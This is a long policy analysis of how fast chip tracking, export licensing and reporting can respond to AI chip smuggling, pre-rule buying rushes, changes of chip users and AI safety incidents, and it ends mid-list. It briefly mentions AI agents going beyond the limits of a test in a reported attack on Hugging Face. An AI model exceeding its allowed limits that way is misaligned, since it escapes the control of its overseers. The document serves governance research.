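# How quickly chip tracking and other compute governance measures can respond to fast-moving events

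## What chip tracking records, and how its delay is measured

Compute governance means regulating and monitoring AI chips to influence who can build and run powerful AI systems. An AI chip (also called a GPU or accelerator) is a processor for large AI workloads, such as training a model or running it for users. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell products, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and they can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

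Developers run these chips by the thousand in data centres. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computation used to train AI came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips, and the rest from longer training runs. Knowing who has how many chips therefore gives a government some idea of who could train a powerful model.

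Chip tracking is the attempt to keep a record of which chips exist, where they are, who holds them and who uses them. For an event already under way, the record is useful only if it is updated, and someone reads it and acts on it, before the event ends.

In the United States the immediate reason for tracking is export control. Since 2022 the government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and companies need a licence from it to send controlled chips to a restricted destination. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the think tank CSET, told Tavenner in an October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that BIS looks for violations using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks,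 in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared. Chips still get through, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Another, more ambitious reason to track chips is that countries may one day agree to limit AI development, and each would then want evidence that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should follow the chips rather than search for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites so that no single site looks large, but the supply chain for chips is narrow. They propose locating each chip once, at the factory or by inspection, and then monitoring it.

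### Stocks, allocations and exports

Chip stocks, allocations and exports behave quite differently, though people often confuse them. The stock is the chips that exist and who holds them. An allocation is how new supply is divided among buyers. An export is a shipment across a border.

Chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates the stock of AI chips from earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

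Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running. The rest were waiting to be installed, which the cloud company CoreWeave said took about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year. A buyer, lawful or not, can't use a chip until somebody installs it, so the authorities have that much more time to track it.

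Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so even a perfect list of owners would leave out most of what a regulator wants to know about these two companies.

Allocation concerns only the new chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their allocation between Google and outside customers could change from one quarter to the next while older chips stayed where they were.

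Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But a customs entry records only that a chip crossed a border on a given date, not where it went afterward. An export ban applies only to future shipments, so chips already in a country stay there and keep running.

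### Five kinds of event

The events a government might want to catch happen at very different speeds. The speeds given here are typical, and individual cases vary.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its licence or the rules do not allow. It takes days to weeks. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user, Feldgoise told Tavenner; a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and every sale on the way is an opening for a smuggler. If the 450,000 chips of 2024 and 2025 had flowed evenly, about 600 would have crossed each day, or more than 18,000 in a month. (Real smuggling presumably comes in lots, so one month's delay might cost nothing or a great deal more.)

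When word gets out that a restriction is coming, buyers bring their orders forward over a period of weeks. These purchases are lawful when made, so there is no violation to find, and the only signs of the rush are quantities and dates. Quarterly figures show these poorly. For example, when Epoch AI converts companies' fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, it assumes a constant rate of sales within each period. That is reasonable for measuring growth, but it spreads a three-week rush evenly across the whole period.

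The users of installed chips can change within minutes or hours. An ordinary cloud customer can start or drop a batch of machines almost at once. Larger deals take longer to negotiate, but they don't require chips to move or change owner either. For example, Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Location records would stay correct but would not show the change of user. Such a change is not necessarily a breach. Chinese customers may generally use chips in data centres outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists, and Epoch AI excludes this use from its smuggling estimates.

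An AI safety incident runs over hours to days. Examples include the theft of a model, or AI agents going beyond the limits of a test, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In such a case, the authorities need to know which chips are running the system and who can stop them, more than how many chips there are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists two related open research questions: what a suitable emergency response plan would be, and which compute a government would need to monitor after ordering a halt.

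Supply shortages build up more slowly, over months. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. A monthly or even quarterly report can be quick enough for shortages, but for the other four it is quick enough only with some luck.

### From an event to an official action

Response time is the time from an event to an official action that changes its course. It is the sum of five delays:

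- Recording: somebody notes that a chip has changed hands, place or user.
- Reporting: the note reaches the authority.
- Matching: the authority compares it with other information and notices that something is wrong.
- Deciding: officials establish what happened and choose a response.
- Acting: they seize the goods, refuse the licence, change the rule or stop the machines, and the measure takes effect.

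Even when the data is good, matching one record against another can add delay. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Neither figure is remarkable alone, but the gap between them is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, although it does not prove it. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended, though BIS may well have noticed sooner by other means.

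Deciding can take even longer, because it requires more evidence than a suspicion. Most of a long inquiry, such as the one into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, falls within this step.

Because the delays add up, one slow step can cancel most of the gain from fast data. In an invented example, a diversion takes 1 day to record, 30 to report, 14 to match, 60 to decide on and 7 to act against, for a total of 112 days. A live feed that cut the reporting delay to zero would reduce the total to 82 days, which is a real improvement but still long after the shipment arrived. Halving the decision time would save the same 30 days without new technology. If the live feed produces more alerts than the staff can check, matching will also take longer, which will offset some of the gain.

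The steps need not always happen in order. An insider's tip can go almost directly to the deciding stage, and an official with the right powers might freeze a shipment first and investigate afterwards. Very fast events probably require such shortcuts. If an incident is over in ten hours and the decision takes two days, the decision comes too late whether the data arrived in a second or an hour.

How much a slow response matters also depends on what counts as the event. An official who learns of a diverted shipment after four months cannot stop it, but the smuggling ring may send many shipments, and the official can still stop later ones. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the broad aim of enforcement is to find and disrupt large rings. A response that takes months has some value for that aim, but very little against a rush of orders before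 a new rule, which happens only once.

### The delay in periodic reports

Most official data on trade and industry arrive at fixed intervals, and the resulting delay is easy to calculate. Let P be the reporting interval, the period one report covers, and let L be the filing lag, the time allowed between the end of that period and the report's arrival.

The authority learns of an event only after the reporting period P ends and the filing lag L has passed. For an event at a random moment in the period, the delay averages L + P/2. The longest delay is L + P, for an event on the first day. Monthly reports due 15 days after the month's end (P = 30, L = 15) have an average delay of 30 days and a maximum of 45. For quarterly reports due after 30 days, the figures are 75 and 120 days.

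Shortening the filing lag therefore reduces the average delay twice as much as shortening the interval by the same number of days. If the filing lag falls by ten days, every event is reported ten days earlier. The same cut to the interval means events are reported five days earlier on average, and ten days earlier in the worst case.

The average is also accurate only if events happen at random times. A smuggler who knows the schedule can ship on the first day of a period and get the full delay of L + P nearly every time, so the worst case is a better guide to deliberate evasion. Even the worst case holds only if reports are honest and complete. If a reseller leaves the sale out, shortening the reporting period will not reveal it.

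Given these figures, a monthly report is too slow for most diversions and far too slow for an incident or a change of user, though it might help against a rush of buying that lasts six or eight weeks. Daily reports would help with diversion and with the rush, but would still arrive after many incidents had ended.

### How growth makes records stale

Delay has a second cost, which depends on how fast the stock is growing. Suppose that the stock multiplies by a factor G each year, at a steady rate. Then d days ago it was G^(−d/365) times its present size, and the share added since is

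1 − G^(−d/365).

If the world's stock of compute triples each year (G = 3), about 13% of it is less than 45 days old and about 30% is less than 120 days old. A register that is 45 or 120 days out of date will be missing the corresponding share, even if every entry was correct when it was made.

The value of 3 is a good estimate for 2025, since Epoch AI found that the global stock of AI compute, in H100-equivalents, tripled that year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from January 2026, put average annual growth since 2022 at a factor of about 3.3, which would raise the two shares to 14% and 32%.

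Growth has probably slowed since. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. This is the growth of additions to the stock, so it can't be used directly as G, but the two are connected. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, buyers added about 13.3 million that year. If additions then grow 2.5 times, they come to about 33 million in 2026, which brings the stock to about 53 million, or 2.7 times the year before. In November 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that compute capacity was growing 2.6 times a year, which is close to these figures whether "capacity" means the stock or sales.

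The table gives the delays for four reporting schedules and the share of the stock that would be missing from a register just before the next report, when the register is most out of date.

| Reports | P (days) | L (days) | Average delay | Worst delay | Missing share, G = 3 | Missing share, G = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | 1 | 1.5 days | 2 days | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Weekly | 7 | 3 | 6.5 days | 10 days | 3.0% | 2.7% |
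| Monthly | 30 | 15 | 30 days | 45 days | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Quarterly | 90 | 30 | 75 days | 120 days | 30.3% | 27.9% |

The choice of G matters less than the choice of schedule. Slower growth in 2026 lowers the percentage, but the number of H100-equivalents it represents still rises because the stock is larger. At the end of 2025, 12.7% of 20 million was about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, already more than the total of about 1.7 million that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had. A year later, 11.5% of 53 million would be about 6 million.

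Real growth is not perfectly steady, so we can check the formula against the sales estimates. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents one quarter before the end of 2025 and about 12 million two quarters before. So 20% of the year-end stock was less than one quarter old and 40% was less than two quarters old. With G = 3, the formula gives 24% and 43%. It fits reasonably well for such round numbers, though it may slightly overstate the missing share.

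These shares refer to computing power. The missing share of physical chips will usually be smaller, because each generation is more powerful than the last. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% while their computing power doubled. A late register therefore mainly lacks the newest and most powerful chips, which are the main target of export controls. The formula also counts only added chips and leaves out older ones that someone has resold or moved since the last report, so the share of the register that is wrong will be larger than the table suggests.

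All this assumes that a register exists. Without one, a government has to work from estimates like Epoch AI's, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. An error that large is several times what a 45-day delay would add. A slow but complete register would therefore be much better than a fast estimate for counting the world's chips, though it would be little help in finding where a particular crate of servers went a few days ago.

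## Where sight of chips is lost between factory and data centre

Servers usually ship with plenty of paperwork, but no single office holds all of it. Each company between the factory and the user keeps records of its own step, mainly for billing, stock-keeping and warranties. Governments usually receive only what customs law, a licence or a reporting rule requires, which is almost nothing for several steps. The table follows one AI chip through an ordinary sale, though the details vary by product and country.

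| Step | Who holds a record | What it contains | When | What a government usually receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer | Orders, direct buyers, planned quantities | Months before delivery | Little, unless a licence requires it |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Wafers made, by design and customer | During production | Little, unless a special rule requires it |
| Packaging | Packaging plant | Finished chips, often with an identity code | At final testing | As for fabrication |
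| Server assembly | Server maker | Serial numbers, model, buyer | At assembly and sale | A customs entry, if the server crosses a border |
| Distributor and reseller | Each seller | Its own buyer, quantity, price | At each sale | A customs entry at a border, little for a resale within a country |
| Warehouse | Owner or warehouse operator | Crates received and released | On arrival and departure | Usually nothing |
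| Data centre | Operator, tenant or both | Machines installed, power drawn | From installation onward | Varies by country, often nothing |
| Cloud customer | Cloud provider | Account, payment, hours of use | Continuously | Usually nothing, unless officials ask |

### Why the factory end is easier to count

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. It sends a design file to a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins each processor to its memory. Very few companies can do either job for the most advanced chips, so a government could count most new AI chips by asking a handful of firms.

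Bookings could also give an early count of chips, because designers have to reserve capacity well ahead. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the timing of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China will depend partly on packaging bookings and the allocation of factory capacity. They also describe a chance to count the chips directly. BIS requires H200s for China to pass through a US testing laboratory on the way from Taiwan, so that the United States can charge a 25% tariff. This chance is unusual because most chips that Taiwan makes for other countries never enter the United States.

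Following individual chips takes more work. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive and open to abuse when there are millions of chips. A cheaper method is to put a secret cryptographic key into each chip at the factory. The German chipmaker Infineon does this, and a buyer can later check that the chip is genuine even if the paperwork is missing. In 2020 Infineon also studied adding location tracking, with the final programming done in secure rooms, and found that it would turn a $2 chip into a $5 chip. The increase ruled the idea out for Infineon, but a few extra dollars would hardly matter on an AI chip that costs tens of thousands.

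A chip's key identifies the chip but not who has it. Even the factory's customer list can mislead, because when a front company places the order, the factory may count the chips correctly but list the wrong buyer. In 2025 TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

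After packaging, companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers and give each server a serial number. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes a case from a Bloomberg investigation. Dell sold 22 servers to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, and the same servers later appeared in documents that a Shanghai company had filed with Chinese authorities. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with the sale. Matching them was simple once someone had both lists, but the match became public only in November 2026, 21 months after Dell had stopped selling to Aperia over concerns about diversion. (Aperia denies wrongdoing.)

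Serial numbers are weaker evidence when an inspector reads them from a sticker. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused in a US case over Supermicro servers allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from real machines and put them on dummies to fool compliance officers.

### Distributors, resellers and shell companies

Once servers are on the market, each seller knows its own buyer and often little else. Nvidia distinguishes its direct customers, such as distributors and server makers, from the indirect customers who buy through them. An indirect customer may be the company that will run the chips or another reseller.

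Warnings about a buyer can also get lost between Nvidia and the companies that assemble its servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singapore-based buyer, on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*. In November 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary still imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from one of Nvidia's assembly partners. Nvidia says it refuses such a sale if the server maker names a blocked company, but its general counsel indicated in testimony that Nvidia may not have told these partners about the block. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigations had not led to charges when the article appeared.

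Smugglers exploit the same gaps. CNAS considers two routes the most likely. In one, shell companies in third countries buy small lots of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large volumes of chips directly from server makers or chip designers, and re-export some of them. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a building, some working servers and a plausible reason to order more.

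Export paperwork doesn't solve this, because the exporter fills it in. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a Californian, Greg Lui, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the shipments allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, with false papers that named permissible end users.

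Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. CNAS proposed in 2025 that companies notify BIS of each export, re-export and change of owner. A dishonest reseller now often has to satisfy only its supplier. Under the proposal it could still lie, but its notices would have to match those of the companies it bought from and sold to.

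### Shipped, stored, installed and in use

A chip has shipped once it leaves the seller. It may then be stored in a crate or warehouse before it is installed in a rack with power and a network connection, and it is in use only when it is running somebody's work. Sales figures include chips as soon as they ship, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

Chips are easiest to lose sight of in storage. A chip in a crate draws no power, answers no signal over a network and has no cloud customers. An inspector who visits only the data centre will not see it either. After Bloomberg reporters pointed out that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen in Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia visited separate warehouses and confirmed that boards of the type in question were there. Nvidia did so more than half a year after the boards were imported, according to The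 Business Times. An Nvidia official would not say how many there were, or where and when Megaspeed would use them. It is unclear whether Nvidia knew of the warehouses before the reporters asked.

An honest buyer may well take delivery of chips before its data centre is ready, so an idle stock does not prove smuggling. Nvidia warned in its accounts for the quarter to October 2025 that shortages of data centres, energy and capital could delay its customers' deployments, and that expanding energy supply takes years. But a smuggler can also claim to be waiting for a data centre, and for several months nobody can show that the claim is false.

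One check before chips ship is to compare the order with the buyer's electricity supply. Supermicro allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Engadget reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips in the case at about 80,000, so 100 megawatts comes to a plausible 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rejects the criticism and says a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a warning sign.

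Refusing to sell to anyone without a finished data centre would block many real projects, but accepting any growth plan would make the check worthless. A seller could ask for the address where the chips will run and the date they will be running, then visit on that date. This would catch a false plan months late, but still before many further orders.

### What data centres know about their users

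Installed chips are easier to find, but the company that runs the building may not know who uses them. In colocation, a customer rents space in another firm's data centre for its own servers, and the operator supplies power, cooling and security. The operator can measure how much electricity a row of racks draws, but it may not know which chips are inside, and has even less reason to know whether the customer rents them out.

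Malaysia has attracted many AI data centres, but its government receives little of this information. In November 2026 its trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because no rule had previously required operators to disclose their customers, most had signed confidentiality agreements with them, and colocation operators may know little about the final users. Malaysia plans to make operators disclose their electricity consumption and the number of controlled GPUs they import, and the ministry also expects to gather customer information under the new requirements. The import count would help reveal missing chips, but only the customer information would help identify who uses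 the rest.

Cloud providers' records are updated faster than any others in the supply chain. Providers already meter use for billing, as Tang and Tran point out, and can in principle cut off a customer in real time. In that respect a rented chip is easier to follow than an exported one. But providers meter use by account, and the account holder may be an intermediary. A Tech Policy Press article gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could, in the same location, be running regional services for an American company or training a model for a middleman with ties to China.

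A customer can also divide a large job among many small rentals. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo noted that if users can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, a reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare payments, identities and access times across accounts, including those of many innocent researchers and start-ups.

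### Order books and delivery queues

Allocation is hard for outsiders to observe for a different reason: it happens before any chips move. When a designer promises next quarter's chips to one cloud company instead of another, it changes who will be able to train large models, but there is no shipment to inspect and no customs entry. The designer knows first, and the server makers learn soon after from their own orders and delivery dates.

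The public sees mainly totals. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said the company had visibility of $0.5 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, but did not break this down by buyer. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported, which was a strong sign that many more chips were coming but did not show who would get them. Its inventories also roughly doubled to $19.8 billion between January and October 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025), but that figure combines raw materials, unfinished products and finished goods.

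The closest thing to a public account of how chips are allocated is Nvidia's quarterly table, which divides data centre revenue between "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies, and everyone else. Between the quarter that ended in January 2026 and the next one, data centre revenue grew by $12.9 billion, and $12.1 billion of that came from customers outside the hyperscale group. Their share of the total rose from 32% to 43%, but the table doesn't show which companies accounted for the increase. In the following quarter, Nvidia also moved one company into the hyperscale group because its business model had changed, and revised the earlier figures to match (Nvidia, 2026).

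Public companies must disclose how much they depend on large customers, but they don't always have to name them. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia listed four direct customers, A to D, that together made up 61% of its revenue. It warned that the letters may not refer to the same companies as in earlier reports, so an outsider cannot follow "Customer A" from one quarter to the next.

All of this information comes late. Nvidia (2025) published results for the quarter to 26 October on 19 November, 24 days later, and Nvidia (2026) took 31 days for the quarter to 26 July. Results come out every 91 days, so a sale appears in them about 70 to 77 days later on average, and 115 to 122 days later at most. The decision about who would get the chips came before the sale, sometimes by several months.

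Some BIS rules already depend on how sellers allocate chips. An applicant for a licence to sell H200s to China must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay within 50% of equivalent shipments to US users, according to Tang and Tran. The seller can work this out from its own books, but BIS can't check it from quarterly accounts, so it has to trust the certificate or ask for the order book. Very few companies hold the important order books, so supplying a confidential monthly copy would be technically easy. The companies would probably object that the data would reveal their customers' plans.

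### Nvidia's change of November 2025

Until late 2025, Nvidia's accounts divided its revenue by where it billed the customer. Singapore accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22% of revenue, in the quarter to 27 July 2025, a share that looked suspicious for such a small country. Nvidia (2025) said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products almost always went elsewhere. It added that over 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips billed in Singapore came from orders by US-based customers.

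On 19 November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and stopped giving a separate figure for Singapore. Nvidia said the new method better represented the geography of its revenue. It later published the July quarter on the new basis too, so readers can compare the two methods on the same sales.

| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
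|---|---|---|
| United States | $23.5 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Singapore | $10.2 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $8.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Other | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $46.7 billion | $46.7 billion |

The new method improves the figure for China, adding $1.2 billion, presumably because some Chinese companies had been billed elsewhere. But outsiders lost a figure that might have shown a sudden change in orders billed through a trading hub. That figure was a poor clue to diversion, but no public figure has replaced it.

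Neither method shows where the chips went, as Nvidia warns. A headquarters can also be a poor guide to who controls a company. Two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese parent companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, which relays a CBS News report. One of them, Aivres, reportedly sent buyers in Southeast Asia at least $5.6 billion worth of chips in roughly the two years to February 2026. If Nvidia goes by the direct customer's headquarters, sales to such a company would count as American. Nvidia also estimated that, in the quarter to October 2025, 86% of its data centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

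### Estimates of diverted chips

Nobody can follow the chips directly, so researchers use known cases to estimate how many have been diverted. CNAS, ChinaTalk (a newsletter on Chinese technology) and Epoch AI have each published an estimate for China. All three estimates are uncertain, as the ranges in Epoch AI's comparison show.

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
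|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS published its estimate in June 2025 and rounded the central figure to 140,000 chips. It simulated the shell-company and cloud-company routes many times, with different guesses for the number of buyers and the size of their orders. As a rough check, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025.

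Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines two methods. The first adds up public allegations of diversion in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts the total down for claims that may be false and up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. The first method gives a central figure of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gives about 700,000. The similarity of these figures is mildly reassuring, though some of the same chips probably appear in both.

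Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 comes from "one estimate", which she does not name. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 fits best because it counts physical chips. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is numerically closer, but it is in H100-equivalents. The unit matters because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

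The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the more than ten schemes revealed by indictments and journalism set only a minimum, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. Public allegations cover 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be 600,000 if 50% were hidden and 3 million if 90% were. Epoch AI assumes that 25% becomes public, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable guess, but more cases will not necessarily improve it, since a rise in detected smuggling could come from more smuggling or better detection.

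Such numbers are good enough for long-term decisions. CNAS used its estimate to argue for a larger BIS budget and rewards for whistleblowers, and both would make sense whether the true figure is 100,000 chips or 500,000. The estimates also suggest where to look, for example at new cloud companies in Southeast Asia with large orders for Blackwells.

Published estimates of chip smuggling are of little use to an official who has to decide today whether to release a shipment, because they name no new buyer or warehouse and came out four to six months after the period they cover. They also can't show a recent change. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but it calculated those for 2024 by dividing a yearly estimate in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so they would not have shown a sudden doubling of smuggling that summer.

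Subtracting the known chips from the world total can't reliably find the missing ones either. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from its ownership estimates because it had not properly subtracted some of Oracle's chips (*Changelog*, 2026). The correction was about 5% of the total, but it was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

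Officials may know more than outsiders do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute. Some evidence suggests that BIS can act on private information well before the public hears of it. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer in the $2.5 billion case long before the indictment made the allegations public.

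## Licences, mandatory reports and registries

Some of BIS's non-public information comes from forms that companies have to file. They file some before a chip moves, others when it crosses a border, and the rest weeks or months later. The early forms describe plans, which the buyer may not follow. The late ones describe completed sales, but the chips may have moved again by the time an official reads the form.

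### Before a shipment, at the border and afterwards

An exporter applying for a licence tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. US regulations normally give BIS and the other departments that review applications up to 90 days to decide or to send a dispute to the President. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant or for a check abroad does not count toward the 90 days.

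It is unclear how long AI chip licences currently take in practice. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has figures for one group of applicants, companies on the Entity List, which may not receive controlled goods without a licence. BIS granted them 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. Approvals for this group have clearly become rarer, but the figures do not include waiting times.

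A law-abiding exporter keeps the chips until it has the licence, so a slow licensing decision does not let them ship without approval. The delay costs the seller money, but BIS can still refuse the licence at the end of its review.

Advance notice is a lighter requirement than a full licence. Under the 2024 rules for certain less powerful chips not meant for data centres, exporters had to tell BIS about a planned sale to China and wait 25 days for permission to use a licence exception, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

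The exporter files an electronic declaration, normally before the goods leave the country, listing the parties, a product code, the value and any licence number. Border officers can hold a shipment if something in the declaration prompts them to check it. But product codes are broad, and a false buyer is hard to tell from a real one in the declaration.

These declarations also feed the published trade statistics, which usually appear about five weeks after the month ends, but officials can see the underlying data much sooner. In August 2026, for example, President Trump signed a proclamation announcing tariffs on polysilicon, a raw material for solar panels. Data from the following week showed some importers bringing in far more than usual, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Restricts Polysilicon Stockpiling Ahead Of December 4 Section 232 Tariffs* (2026). The Commerce Department's rule against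 stockpiling took effect 47 days after the proclamation. If officials read the data promptly, they spent most of those 47 days deciding what to do and writing the rule.

Matching one country's records with another's is harder. Crowell's *CBP Issues Notice Of Rulemaking On Executive Order 14411* (2026) reports that, according to US customs, its codes for foreign manufacturers are not always unique and do not always arrive early enough to be useful. The agency is considering collecting the declarations that foreign exporters file with their own governments. This would apply only to goods entering the United States, so it would miss a server going from Taiwan to Malaysia.

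The table compares the main records. "None" in the fourth column means that an honest filing arrives before the chips leave.

| Record | Interval | Filing lag | Worst-case age on arrival | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence application | Each planned sale | Filed before export | None | Whether the buyer keeps to the plan |
| Laboratory certificate for H200s | Each shipment | Filed before export | None | Who uses the chips after delivery |
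| Malaysian export permit | Each planned shipment | Filed before export | None | Chips that leave without a permit |
| US export declaration | Each shipment | Normally filed before departure | None | Whether the named buyer is genuine |
| Monthly report under the November 2026 rule | 1 month | Until the next month's first business day | About 34 days | What happens after delivery |
| Published US trade statistics | 1 month | About 35 days | About 66 days | The chip model and the buyer |
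| Nvidia's public accounts | 91 days | 24 to 31 days | 115 to 122 days | The chip model, the place and most buyers |

A monthly report is frequent by the standards of US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 743* requires exporters of certain goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, to report only twice a year, and it does not require reports of re-exports. A sale on the first day of a reporting period is at least six months old when BIS learns of it.

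A smuggler who files nothing appears in these records only if a supplier's filing mentions the same chips.

### The January 2026 rule on H200s

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January. The change covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

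TPP is the measure of chip performance that US export rules use to set thresholds. It is roughly a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but more and faster memory.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports from third countries and exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, so every H200 shipment under the new policy has to pass through US customs.

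An applicant has to do the following, among other things:

- State how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there.
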